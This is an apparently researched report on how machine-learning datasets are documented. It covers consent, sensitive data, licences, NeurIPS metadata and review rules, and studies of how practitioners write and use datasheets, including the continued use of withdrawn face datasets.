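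Neither the hosting site nor the user's software has to act on these conditions. The Croissant specification leaves it to whoever reads the file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies such as DUO, so a program can ignore the conditions, load the images and still comply with Croissant.

MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant files, and the Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone, but neither reports how many of these state a condition of use. A hosting site can generate the Croissant file from the dataset card, and the file will then repeat any mistake in the card's licence tag. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) observes that sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle publish guidance on licences but don't review what users enter, and that users often leave the fields empty.

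Restrictions are much easier to enforce when someone controls access to the files. GA4GH, the genomics alliance behind DUO, lists the European Genome-phenome Archive among the projects that use DUO codes. An archive that releases data only to approved applicants can refuse a request that doesn't match the code. On a site with open downloads, the same code only informs users of the restriction. Jewitt and colleagues therefore advise rights holders who need compliance to combine a restrictive licence with a contract or controlled access.

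The codes still help people on open sites who want to comply. Nobody can read the terms of 1,034 medical datasets before every project. OBO Foundry hopes that researchers will eventually be able to search for all the datasets "that can be used to study melanoma by a commercial entity". Such a search would miss datasets with blank entries and wrongly include some with incorrect entries, but researchers would have far fewer licences to trace by hand.

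## Who writes the answers and why many are incomplete

Blank and wrong entries are common partly because no one person knows everything that belongs in a datasheet. The people who collected the data know whom they approached and what they promised. Annotators, the workers who label the data, may have looked at more of it than anyone else. Lawyers know what the contracts allow. If the data came from a hospital or a website, the staff there may be the only ones who know what the people in the data agreed to. The person who writes the datasheet is usually an engineer or researcher who did one part of this work, and sometimes an outsider who did none of it.

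### Documenting a dataset years later

Gebru and colleagues had not created the film review dataset they documented. Where they could find no answer, they wrote that it was unknown to them. That is much better than a blank, which could mean that the question doesn't apply, that the writer skipped it or that the answer is embarrassing. Readers can see that someone looked and that somebody else may still know.

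Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, did the same for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had taken the books from the website Smashwords by 2015. Google trained its language model BERT on BookCorpus, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. The original description consisted of one paragraph and six statistics. The creators had since stopped distributing the dataset, and Bandy and Vincent got the files only through a security flaw in the creators' website.

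| Question | Answer for BookCorpus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many books? | 7,185 different ones, not 11,038 | Comparison of the files |
| Can anyone identify individuals? | Likely yes | Authors' email addresses in a sample of books |
| Did the authors consent? | No | Copyright notices in the books, a newspaper article |
| Did anyone notify them? | Likely no | The same article |
| Was there an ethics review? | Likely no | The original paper doesn't mention one |
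| Who collected the books, and for what pay? | Unknown | None |
| When? | Unknown | None, except that it was before December 2015 |

The answers about what people did are weaker than the answers about the files. Bandy and Vincent answered "Likely no" on ethics review, which is shaky because a team can get approval and not mention it. In their one-page summary they wrote "None stated", which is more accurate. They also answered "Likely no" when asked whether third parties had restricted the dataset, just after quoting notices in which authors forbade redistribution.

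The estimate that about 3,490 authors had books in the dataset comes from mistakenly multiplying by 7,815 instead of 7,185. The correct result is about 3,200. The dataset's creators could have made an estimate unnecessary by saving the authors' names when they downloaded the books.

Documentation this late does little for the books' authors. At least 406 of the books were free when the dataset's creators collected them but cost money on Smashwords by April 2021. Their authors had changed the terms, but the dataset still contained the full texts.

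### What people write on Hugging Face

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined every dataset card on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Of the site's 24,065 datasets, 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any content, and those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, but a popular dataset may also attract people willing to complete its card. The card's author may not be the dataset's creator, since the recommended template includes a line thanking a user "for adding this dataset".

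A section counted as complete if it had anything under its heading, so section length is more revealing. In the top 100 cards, 36.2% of the text described the dataset in general and 33.6% described its structure. "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and limitations, made up 2.1% of the text. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues describe the 2.1% as the share of cards that contain the section, but that can't be right, because even among datasets with no downloads, 7.9% of the cards had all five sections.

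The 2.1% doesn't measure answers about sensitive data, which belong in the section on how the creators made the dataset. That section was also short at every level of popularity. Difficulty is probably part of the reason. An internal Hugging Face study in 2022 found that limitations were the hardest part of a card to write, whereas a list of columns only has to be copied.

These figures are out of date, because the site has since grown many times over. A small recent check suggests that detail is still uneven. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) looked for high-quality examples and chose ten datasheets and ten model cards, the equivalent documents for models, but still found repetition and inconsistent detail.

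### Fourteen practitioners and a long form

The best evidence on why people write so little comes from Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. Two of the five researchers also co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets". In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 14 people from four teams at one large technology company. They then gave the participants a 15-page Word document containing the datasheet questions, asked them to answer for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again.

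Only one of the 11 datasheets in the study was detailed throughout. Its author spent five or six hours on the exercise, but only one or two of those on the datasheet questions. The others took between 30 minutes and three hours. Most people answered the opening yes-or-no question and ignored the request for details. When they didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one person asked a colleague for help, to confirm a single answer.

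What people knew about a dataset depended on their job. Data scientists, who typically received data after others had processed it, often couldn't say how or when it had been collected. Software engineers, who worked closer to the source, struggled with the questions on labelling. Two people using web-scraped data said they trusted the team that supplied it to have acted properly, so any answer they gave about consent would have been a guess.

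Participants felt that documentation took time away from tasks their employer valued more. "My job is to ship stuff," one said. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." They said they would put more effort into documentation if doing so sped up the company's approvals.

They were also unsure who would read their answers. Many wrote for themselves and left their team's terms unexplained. Twelve of the 14 had chosen datasets that would stay inside the company, and they mainly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset. They rarely mentioned whether the use might hurt someone. Five people gave some form of "no" when asked if there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. Another objected to the question about impact on data subjects, saying that any data could be abused.

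Heger and colleagues warn against treating the study as a test of datasheets. Dataset creators are supposed to adapt the questions and answer them in stages, but these participants got the whole list at once. Ten of them also chose datasets that change continuously, which the format was not designed for. But it isn't unusual for an employer to send out a long form without setting aside time for it, and the study is good evidence of the answers that result.

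### The risk in an honest answer

Some creators have the time and the facts to answer but also have a legal reason not to. Suppose a company's datasheet states that a dataset contains people's medical details and that none of those people consented. If the company has no other legal ground for using the data, anyone who sues it can use the datasheet as written proof that it knew what it held, whereas blank answers would give them less evidence.

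It is hard to tell how often this fear affects the answers, because a creator who leaves a blank for legal reasons is unlikely to say so. One of Heger and colleagues' participants expected the opposite, that datasheets would make engineers worry less about being disciplined for a mistake. But most participants were documenting internal data, which outsiders would never see.

Documenting too little also carries risks. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) warns that models without ethical documentation may face legal scrutiny. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, which is difficult without records, but they can show those records to a regulator without publishing them. A cautious company therefore has good reason to keep a full account privately and publish a short one, which leaves dataset users with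 little information.

### The workers whom the templates leave out

*Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) objects to the format itself, arguing that standard templates treat a dataset as a finished object and divide people neatly into creators, users and data subjects. But many datasets pass through outsourcing companies, where workers apply categories chosen by a client. The creator's account can leave out the workers' doubts and the client's power to overrule them.

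Suppose a client tells annotators to label every face as male or female, and several say they often can't tell. The datasheet might truthfully report that trained annotators labelled gender without mentioning their objection. Gebru and colleagues included a question about who collected the data and how much they were paid, but the dataset's creator answers it on the workers' behalf. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) points out that practical knowledge of data work often stays with the workers and can disappear when they leave.

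Miceli and colleagues spent two and a half years with outsourcing companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, where they held 33 interviews and five design workshops. The workers wanted documents that describe the task, the team and the pay, and that also let them send comments back to the client. The researchers propose documenting the production process rather than only the dataset, and doing so with the workers while the work is going on.

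Consulting annotators would help most with sensitive data. An annotator who notices a passport number can report it before release, and people can spot details that software misses, as they did in the scanned tobacco documents. It would help less with consent, because someone labelling a photograph usually doesn't know what the person in it agreed to. Workers may also hesitate to criticise a client whose contract pays their wages.

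More recent projects avoid that last problem by working outside the client's control. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), data workers and the organisation PersonalData.IO spent seven months investigating the industry together. The workers drew on their own experience to gather information about companies, and the group wrote its consent form jointly. Such research can reveal things that no client would put in a datasheet, but people who download a dataset won't see the research unless the documentation links to it.

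### What software can fill in

Gebru and colleagues opposed automated datasheets because they wanted creators to reflect. Heger and colleagues' participants wanted as much automation as possible, to save effort and to keep documents current when the data changes every day. The participants' answers weaken the case for doing everything by hand, since most of them had to be prompted before they connected the questions with possible harm. Some did say that the exercise made them think, including about other datasets, but mechanical tasks such as counting rows prompt little reflection.

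Croissant Baker, an open-source tool from May 2026, automates the counting. It reads a folder of files on the creator's own computer and produces a Croissant file listing their sizes, columns and data types. This took 32 seconds for one large collection of hospital records. The tool failed on one of 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, and its data types matched those in the creators' own Croissant files for 97.9% of the 235 fields they had in common. That score measures how well the tool tells numbers from dates and text, and doesn't cover information about the people in the data.

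A person still has to type in the licence, the creator and any description of sensitive data. In *Croissant Baker*, the sample command for a set of hospital records includes a statement that the data is de-identified, and the tool simply copies this statement into the file. *Croissant Baker* says that datasheets are still needed to explain how the data was collected.

| Subject | What software can get from the files | What it can't |
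|---|---|---|
| Size and structure | Nearly everything | What an unexplained column means |
| Errors | Duplicates, empty files | Why they are there |
| Sensitive data | Likely names, faces and identity numbers | Whether it has found them all |
| Dates | Time stamps | Whether they show when someone made the data or only copied it |
| Licence | Notices inside the files | Whether the licensor held the rights |
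| Ethics review | Nothing, unless someone saved the paperwork | Whether a board approved the project |
| Notice and consent | Nothing, unless someone saved the forms | What people understood and agreed to |

Consent leaves no trace in the data. If the woman in a photograph later withdraws hers, the correct answer changes but the file doesn't.

If the creators keep separate records, software could match each photograph to a signed form, count those without one and update the total when someone withdraws consent. It would still accept a form signed by a fraudster, as Sony's project showed.

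Heger and colleagues sensibly suggest that software should handle simple facts and prompt people about the rest. For instance, a creator who reports that a dataset identifies demographic groups could get advice on testing for unequal performance. The same approach would suit consent, where a creator who reports that people consented could be required to attach the wording of the consent form.

The makers of Croissant Baker also suggest that AI agents could propose a description or licence from a project's web page for a person to check. This is reasonable for published facts, but information about consent is often unpublished. A plausible guess would then be worse than answering "unknown", because readers would take it for a fact.

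## How conference and ethics reviewers use the answers

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study complained that nobody rewarded them for documentation. Researchers who submit a dataset to a conference do have an incentive, because reviewers can demand fuller answers and the organisers can reject the paper. NeurIPS, for example, has run a separate track for dataset papers since 2021 and received 1,995 submissions to it in 2025.

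Most other conferences ask for less. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) compared conferences' rules and found that the main computer vision conferences neither required nor promoted datasheets or data checklists. That is unfortunate, since computer vision researchers create many of the datasets that show people's faces. Language conferences are stricter. ACL Rolling Review, which handles their reviewing, announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that authors' checklist answers, including those on data collection, would become public with each accepted paper. A misleading answer can lead to desk rejection, which means the paper is rejected without completing the normal review.

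### What authors did when datasheets were optional

NeurIPS at first required dataset papers to include a link to the data and a clear licence, but only encouraged the use of a datasheet or similar template. It also drew on datasheets when it wrote a new checklist for papers (NeurIPS, 2021). *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers from the first three years of the Datasets and Benchmarks track.

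| Year | Papers examined | Share with a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | All 73 | 48% |
| 2022 | All 85 | 62% |
| 2023 | 80 of 193, chosen at random | 53% |

The true shares may be higher, because Wu and colleagues looked only at the submitted material and would have missed a datasheet on a hosting site. The fall in 2023 may also be smaller than it looks, because the sample covered 80 of 193 papers and the share for the whole year could plausibly lie between 45% and 61%.

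Only 96 of the papers (40%) discussed ethics, even though Wu and colleagues counted any reasoning about ethics, potential harms or broader impacts, in the paper or its supplement. The percentages in the table imply that about 130 papers had a datasheet, so the researchers found no discussion of ethics in at least about 34 papers with one, despite the template's questions on ethics review and harm. Some of these datasets may have had nothing to do with people. In other cases, the authors probably gave short answers and left some questions blank, as Heger and colleagues' participants did.

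Authors who raised privacy mostly wrote about removing identifying details, such as faces and number plates. Wu and colleagues found little discussion of what researchers owe the people in a dataset, or of whether privacy requires better consent procedures. Information about workers was also incomplete. Of the 41 papers that used crowd workers, 13 didn't name the platform that supplied them.

Reviewers also accepted papers that lacked a licence, although the rules required one. Wu and colleagues put the number at 36 in their text but 30 in their table of licences, without explaining the difference. That is between 13% and 15% of the papers.

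### How metadata became compulsory

In 2024 NeurIPS encouraged authors to supply a Croissant file, which many found a burden. By the next year, Hugging Face, Kaggle and other hosting sites could generate the file automatically. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) announced in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the file would be required, arguing that reviewers had lacked a reliable, standard way to assess datasets.

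The sites fill in only the core fields, such as the name and licence. In 2025, NeurIPS found that 11.9% of files still lacked licence information at first submission. The RAI fields were optional that year, and few authors completed them. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) made a minimal set of them compulsory for every dataset submission.

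NeurIPS has never required a datasheet, so an author who attached all fifty answers in 2021 did more than the rules required. In 2026, a licence, some technical details and eight Responsible AI (RAI) fields are enough to meet them.

### The eight required fields

| Field | What authors describe |
|---|---|
| rai:dataLimitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses to avoid |
| rai:dataBiases | Groups or situations that the data over- or under-represents |
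| rai:personalSensitiveInformation | Personal or sensitive information in the data |
| rai:dataUseCases | What the data measures, and which uses the authors have validated |
| rai:dataSocialImpact | Likely benefits and harms, and any precautions |
| rai:hasSyntheticData | Whether any of the data is synthetic |
| prov:wasDerivedFrom | Earlier datasets that this one draws on |
| prov:wasGeneratedBy | How people and software collected, cleaned and labelled the data |

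No field is named for consent, notice or withdrawal. The full RAI vocabulary that MLCommons published in 2024 has no such field either, though it has one for the number of labels per item. MLCommons modelled several fields, including those on social impact and biases, on Hugging Face's documentation. Hugging Face's dataset card has no heading for consent, so the omission may have come from there. Croissant's newer permission codes can record limits that participants set when they consented, but NeurIPS doesn't require the codes.

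Authors may still mention consent in their answers. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the fields, prompts them to document "the legal and ethical basis" for including sensitive information. For medical data, they should also report whether an ethics review took place and what it concluded. A careful author whose participants signed consent forms would mention them here.

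An author can answer this prompt in full without mentioning consent. A European company, for example, could simply name legitimate interest as its legal basis. The prompt is also easy to miss for a collection of street photographs, because faces aren't among the categories of sensitive information that the editor lists. For posts and other material from internet users, authors should acknowledge that people may have disclosed personal details, but the prompt doesn't cover whether those people knew about the dataset.

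Authors could also describe consent in the field on how the data came about. There the editor prompts them to describe crowd workers' pay, the platform and how they screened the workers. These prompts cover the people who label a photograph more than the people in it. NeurIPS also has a longer guideline with examples for each field, but authors in a hurry will rely on the editor's prompts.

### From the author to the reviewer

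The author uploads the dataset to a hosting site, downloads the Croissant file, and adds the RAI fields in the editor or by hand. If an answer doesn't fit the format, for example because it contains equations, the author can refer to a section of the paper instead.

Next, the author runs the file through a validator. NeurIPS lists four checks: whether the file is valid JSON (a common text format for data), whether it follows the Croissant rules, whether it has all the required RAI fields, and whether software can load records in a reasonable time. None of these tests whether an answer is true, so a file could pass all four even if its author wrongly wrote that the dataset contained no sensitive information.

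After the 6 May 2026 deadline, NeurIPS ran its own checks and desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file. It then gave reviewers an automated report on each remaining dataset. The report covers whether the links work, the hosting site is acceptable, and the core and RAI fields are present.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge the content by checking that authors have adequately documented matters such as limitations, biases and sensitive information, and to respond in proportion to any problem. Authors can fix unclear wording during the discussion that follows the reviews. Reviewers refer more serious gaps to the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the paper's reviews. They also refer empty or placeholder text, which may now lead to desk rejection. The card for the scanned tobacco documents has such a placeholder, "More Information Needed", under sensitive information.

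This should get rid of blank answers but will do much less about wrong ones, because reviewers have limited means of finding them. In 2026 they had four weeks to review all their assigned papers, and the dataset track's rules forbade them to use language models. They don't have to read supplementary material. For datasets larger than 4 GB, authors supply a small sample, which makes inspection practical but will usually miss rare problems. Larson and colleagues needed nine people to search the tobacco documents for personal data.

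Inspection fell far short with LAION-5B. The paper that introduced the dataset was among those Wu and colleagues examined, so it had passed review before a researcher found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Reviewers couldn't have looked through all the images, but they could have insisted on a more thorough search before release.

Reviewers need access to the data, which can conflict with what participants agreed to. NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to restrict access only when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. The process of applying for access must be quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed for many years. Authors may not use the exception to put data behind a transfer agreement for other reasons. The Imperial team promised to share its photographs of heads only with research institutions that sign a licence, and it's unclear whether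 such a dataset would qualify for the exception. If it didn't, the team would have to keep its promise and publish elsewhere.

### "People whose asset is used"

Every NeurIPS paper must also include a checklist. Authors answer each question "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS tells them that "No" is generally not grounds for rejection, and instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. This is sensible for questions about consent, because authors who expected to be punished for a "No" would have good reason to be vague.

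"N/A" is less helpful because NeurIPS defines it as either "not applicable" or "not available". An author whose data contains no people and one who doesn't know whether people consented could both choose it. A reviewer would have to rely on the justification to tell them apart.

The wording on consent has also changed. An earlier NeurIPS checklist included a question about whether and how authors had obtained consent from "people whose data" they were using. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used almost the same wording in its 2024 guidelines. More recent NeurIPS guidance refers instead to consent from "people whose asset is used".

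The checklist uses "assets" to mean things like code, data and models, so the person whose asset is used is most naturally its owner. If a hospital releases a set of X-rays, the set is the hospital's asset, and a researcher could truthfully report that the hospital had agreed without mentioning the patients. The older phrase "people whose data" could also mean owners, but it at least suggested the people in the data. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* also explained consent in terms of the data owner's permission.

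NeurIPS has a much clearer rule in its Code of Ethics, where it expects anyone who creates a dataset "with real data of real people" to ask participants for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. It also expects datasets to expose as little identifying information as possible unless the people concerned have given informed consent. Copying the first rule into the checklist and the RAI editor would remove most of the ambiguity with almost no effort.

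The rule has a generous exception for web-scraped data. CommonPool's creators could have complied by explaining that nobody can contact the people in 12.8 billion images. But authors who give that explanation would still have to state that they had no consent, and reviewers could then ask whether the reason was good enough.

### When a doubt goes to ethics reviewers

Specialist ethics reviewers see a paper only if someone flags it. NeurIPS tells ordinary reviewers to flag a paper when it appears to raise an ethical issue and they aren't confident they can judge its severity or suggest a remedy. One of its examples is uncertainty over whether the collection of a dataset "respects privacy and consent". Reviewers who feel confident address the issue in their own review.

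Having reviewers refer only the papers they have doubts about saves the specialists' time, but it works only if reviewers recognise the limits of their knowledge. A reviewer who thinks that a Creative Commons licence settles the question of consent will have no doubts and won't flag the paper. A reviewer who never thinks about consent won't flag it either, and this oversight is more likely when no field is named for consent. A rule that sent every dataset with identifiable people and no stated consent to a specialist would catch more of these cases, though it might also produce more referrals than the specialists could handle.

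NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* include data privacy, copyright and consent among the areas that ethics reviewers assess. They write comments that the other reviewers, the area chair and the authors can read, and the authors may reply. According to NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs, who run the conference, can do so in extreme cases, however good the science is.

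By the time a paper reaches ethics review, the authors have already collected the data. A reviewer can press them to explain their choices, remove some records or restrict access, but can't give people the choice they should have had before collection. A university's review board can require that choice because it sees the plan first. NeurIPS expects researchers who interact directly with participants to go through their own institution's process, or an informal equivalent if none exists. Scraping involves no such interaction, so conference reviewers may be the first outside the team to consider the people in a scraped dataset.

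### Would scores work better than descriptions?

Winata and colleagues object that datasheets describe a dataset without assessing it. The questions are open-ended and have no criteria for a good answer, so reviewers have to rely on their own interpretation. Authors can provide vague metadata, and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to evaluate it properly. Winata and colleagues warn that the checks may become mere formalities.

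Their alternative, DataRubrics, is a set of criteria covering ten aspects of a dataset, such as where the data came from, who labelled it and how the creators checked its quality. A person or a language model chooses from defined labels, gives reasons and cites the part of the paper that supports them. This makes the judgement easier to check, because a reviewer who disagrees can read the same passage.

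None of DataRubrics' ten aspects is consent, privacy or licensing, so it would need new criteria to help reviewers with the answers about people. Those criteria would be difficult to choose. If a conference awarded points for detail, CommonPool's long answer on consent might score higher than Samson and colleagues' plain admission that there was no consent, though the admission is clearer.

The conference would do better to score answers on whether a reader can tell if people agreed, and to what. Samson and colleagues would do well by that standard. Sony's datasheet for FHIBE would too, but it would lose some points for summarising the consent form instead of quoting it. If the conference instead awarded points for having obtained consent, an honest "no" would get the lowest score, and authors would learn to avoid it.

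Scores would also contain mistakes. Winata and colleagues had experts label 100 NeurIPS papers using the rubric, and a second expert checked each one. When the team re-examined 100 of those labels with help from the language model GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from mistaking human-written annotations for a model's, and the automatic assessments contained similar errors. Careful reading should usually settle such questions. Consent is harder to assess because the paper gives only the authors' account, so an invented consent procedure could score as well as a real one.

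A short rubric for consent would still help, because reviewers would all look for the same facts. Software could apply it before submission, when authors can still correct both their answers and the software's mistakes. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a similar trial at NeurIPS, in which a language model checked papers against the conference's paper checklist and only the authors saw the results.

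### Whether the answers change decisions

In a NeurIPS survey after the 2025 round, 69% of the reviewers who responded found the new automated metadata reports useful or very useful, and 70% said the compliance checklist helped them work more efficiently. Among authors, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough. But a reviewer could find a report useful for spotting broken links without reading the answer on sensitive information, which few authors supplied that year.

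Of the track's 2,680 reviewers, 155 (about 6%) replied to the survey, and 11% of those said they had judged the paper without looking at the dataset. The share among all reviewers may well be higher, since people who put little effort into reviewing are probably less likely to complete a survey about it.

NeurIPS's account of the 2025 round omits how many papers the conference rejected over metadata, how many papers reviewers flagged for privacy or consent, and what happened to the flagged papers. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a poor answer on consent has ever caused NeurIPS to reject a paper that reviewers otherwise liked.

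In a sample of 100 NeurIPS papers, Winata and colleagues found that accepted and rejected papers described guidelines for data collection at similar rates. They infer that the conference's standards influence even the papers it rejects. But the rates would also be similar if reviewers ignored the documentation. The finding also concerns how authors collected and labelled data, so it is weak evidence about consent.

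NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion for every accepted paper, so researchers could count how often reviewers mention consent and how often the authors then change their answers. Rejected papers would be harder to study, because their reviews become public only if the authors choose, and authors whose papers were rejected over consent have little reason to make the reviews public.

An experiment would give a firmer answer. NeurIPS already runs randomised trials of its review process, with approval from an institutional review board. It could give some reviewers a specific prompt about data subjects' consent and the others the usual instructions, then compare the flags, requests for changes and final decisions.

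## How researchers and engineers use the answers when choosing data

Reviewers usually see a dataset once, around its release, but researchers and engineers may keep choosing it for another twenty years, mostly without anyone checking their choice. The answers about consent and sensitive data help the people in the dataset only if these users read them, recognise a problem and act on it.

### The choices open to a user

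A user who finds a worrying answer has more options than ignoring it or giving up on the data.

| Decision | An answer that might lead to it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the data | Nobody knows where the records came from | The project may need a replacement |
| Request restricted access | People agreed to share their data only with approved researchers | The application takes time and may fail |
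| Seek new ethics approval | Consent covered a different study | A board can approve the new study but can't supply the missing consent |
| Filter records | Some people refused, or limited their consent | It works only if the creators recorded who they were |
| Limit the task | Consent covers research but not products | Someone may later reuse the model for the excluded task |
| Pass conditions on | The conditions also cover derived datasets or models | Later users may drop them |

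Filtering data by consent requires records that few creators keep. The Korean team that filmed debates could leave 11 people out of its published footage because it had asked everyone separately about release. Filtering can also skew the data if the people who refused differ from those who agreed.

Rejecting a dataset is easier when there is a substitute. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes an audit that led MIT to withdraw Tiny Images, a dataset that hundreds of computer vision papers had used. The audit also inspired a version of the ImageNet dataset with blurred faces, and PASS, an image dataset with no people in it, which may be enough for a team that wants a model to recognise furniture.

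Users also have to look beyond the datasheet. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises them to watch for consent problems that the creators didn't mention, because circumstances may have changed since release and a new use can create new problems.

### From a vague answer to a decision

For an experiment with machine-learning engineers, reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) wrote a datasheet with a vague answer on consent. It described photographs of faces from a photo-sharing website. The people who posted the photographs knew they were public and had chosen permissive Creative Commons licences, but the people pictured had not necessarily agreed. In Boyd's scenario, a chain of jewellery shops wants software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

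An engineer working for the shops can't tell from the answer "Not necessarily" whether some people agreed or nobody asked them. The engineer can write to the dataset's creators to find out, and to ask whether they recorded who agreed. If the creators asked nobody, or don't reply, the engineer should treat the answer as "no". The engineer can't filter the data by consent in that case, because they have no record of it.

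The engineer next has to consider detection and recognition separately. To detect faces, the software only has to learn what a face looks like, and the shops could film volunteers from their own staff, as one of Boyd's participants suggested. That footage would also resemble real footage from the shops more closely than internet photographs do, though employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. Recognition is legally riskier, because it could bring the photographs under the EU's stricter rules for biometric data.

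A defensible decision is to reject the photographs for both tasks, start with staff footage for detection, and record the reasons so that a colleague doesn't download the same dataset six months later. This decision doesn't settle whether the shops should be watching their customers in this way. The datasheet doesn't cover those customers because they aren't in the training data.

### What 23 engineers noticed

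Boyd gave this scenario to 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it, with an average of 3.5 years of experience. All got a description of the project and 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that most showed white men. Eleven, picked at random, also got the datasheet. They all worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with direct questions about ethical or legal issues.

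| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The participant who never raised an issue was also the only one who had a datasheet and didn't read it.

Seven of the 11 people with the datasheet raised issues, compared with four of the 12 without it. That is a large difference, but the groups were small. If the same 11 people would have spoken up with or without the datasheet, a random split would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. What people were reading when they spoke is better evidence. Four of the seven raised their first issue while looking at the datasheet. Two of those four were reading its vague answer on consent, and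 one asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?"

A plain "no" also affected one participant, who had joked through much of the datasheet and repeatedly said that the answers didn't matter for the task. After reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, the participant said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

Boyd's results are less encouraging about what people do after they notice a problem. Many participants worried about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. They had far more ideas for addressing the shortage of women and darker-skinned people, partly because the interview included a question about it. Two participants had the poor idea of digitally darkening white people's faces, and only one of them decided against it. Four people, all with datasheets, suggested finding another dataset, and one person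 without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

Participants were making plans in an exercise, with no manager waiting for the model and no delay to explain. Almost everyone with a datasheet opened it, but Boyd had put it in front of them, whereas engineers at work may have to look for one. The study also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when participants were probably more alert than usual to racial bias and policing. Boyd could count only what people said, and those without a datasheet may have noticed as much as those with one but not mentioned it because they thought it irrelevant to the task.

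All 12 of them did name an issue by the end of the interview. Boyd concludes that just asking engineers about ethical problems might help a lot. A question from a manager takes less work than a datasheet, but the engineer would still need the datasheet's facts to answer it properly.

A datasheet can also reassure people too much. One participant took its existence as a sign that others had probably already raised the concerns. That participant still read it critically, but a busier one might not have.

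### Use after withdrawal

Users also have to hear about a problem before they can act on it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened to three datasets of faces and people. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M had withdrawn them in April 2019, while Labeled Faces in the Wild remained available. Undark's *Limits to Growth* (2021) describes DukeMTMC as 14 hours of footage, mostly of students, from a busy intersection on Duke University's campus in 2014. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs of public figures from the web.

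Peng and colleagues first listed the datasets and models that others had derived from these three. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, to find papers citing any of them. One of the researchers read a sample to see which had used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
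| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | Not withdrawn |

The samples cover about a fifth of the papers citing each withdrawn dataset, so about 275 papers from 2020 alone probably used MS-Celeb-1M and about 370 used DukeMTMC. Some of the researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal. But Peng and colleagues couldn't find every derivative and didn't count use outside published research.

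Much of the data was still easy to get. In 2021 the original MS-Celeb-1M was available from two file-sharing and archive sites, and five derived datasets still contained its images. The original DukeMTMC was no longer available, but two derived datasets containing its images were. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, had earlier counted 135 papers using DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of which used a derived dataset. Someone who downloads a derived dataset may never visit the original's website, so a notice there would not have reached most of these users.

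Neither dataset had such a notice. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website was left with filler text. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university ethics board's rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. A researcher who found a dead link could reasonably have thought the server was broken.

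Peng and colleagues also found people ignoring limits that the creators had stated. MS-Celeb-1M was for non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 code repositories with models trained on it allowed commercial use. The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild added a disclaimer in 2019 that nobody should use it to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial purposes, but four companies were still advertising their systems' scores on it. In their datasheet for the same dataset, Gebru and colleagues had also advised against high-stakes uses.

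The creators could hardly have foreseen all this in 2007, when face recognition worked too poorly on such photographs for anyone to sell it. They also couldn't foresee what others would add to the dataset. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 made new applications possible, such as recognising people who wear face masks. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness".

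### Medical papers built on data of unknown origin

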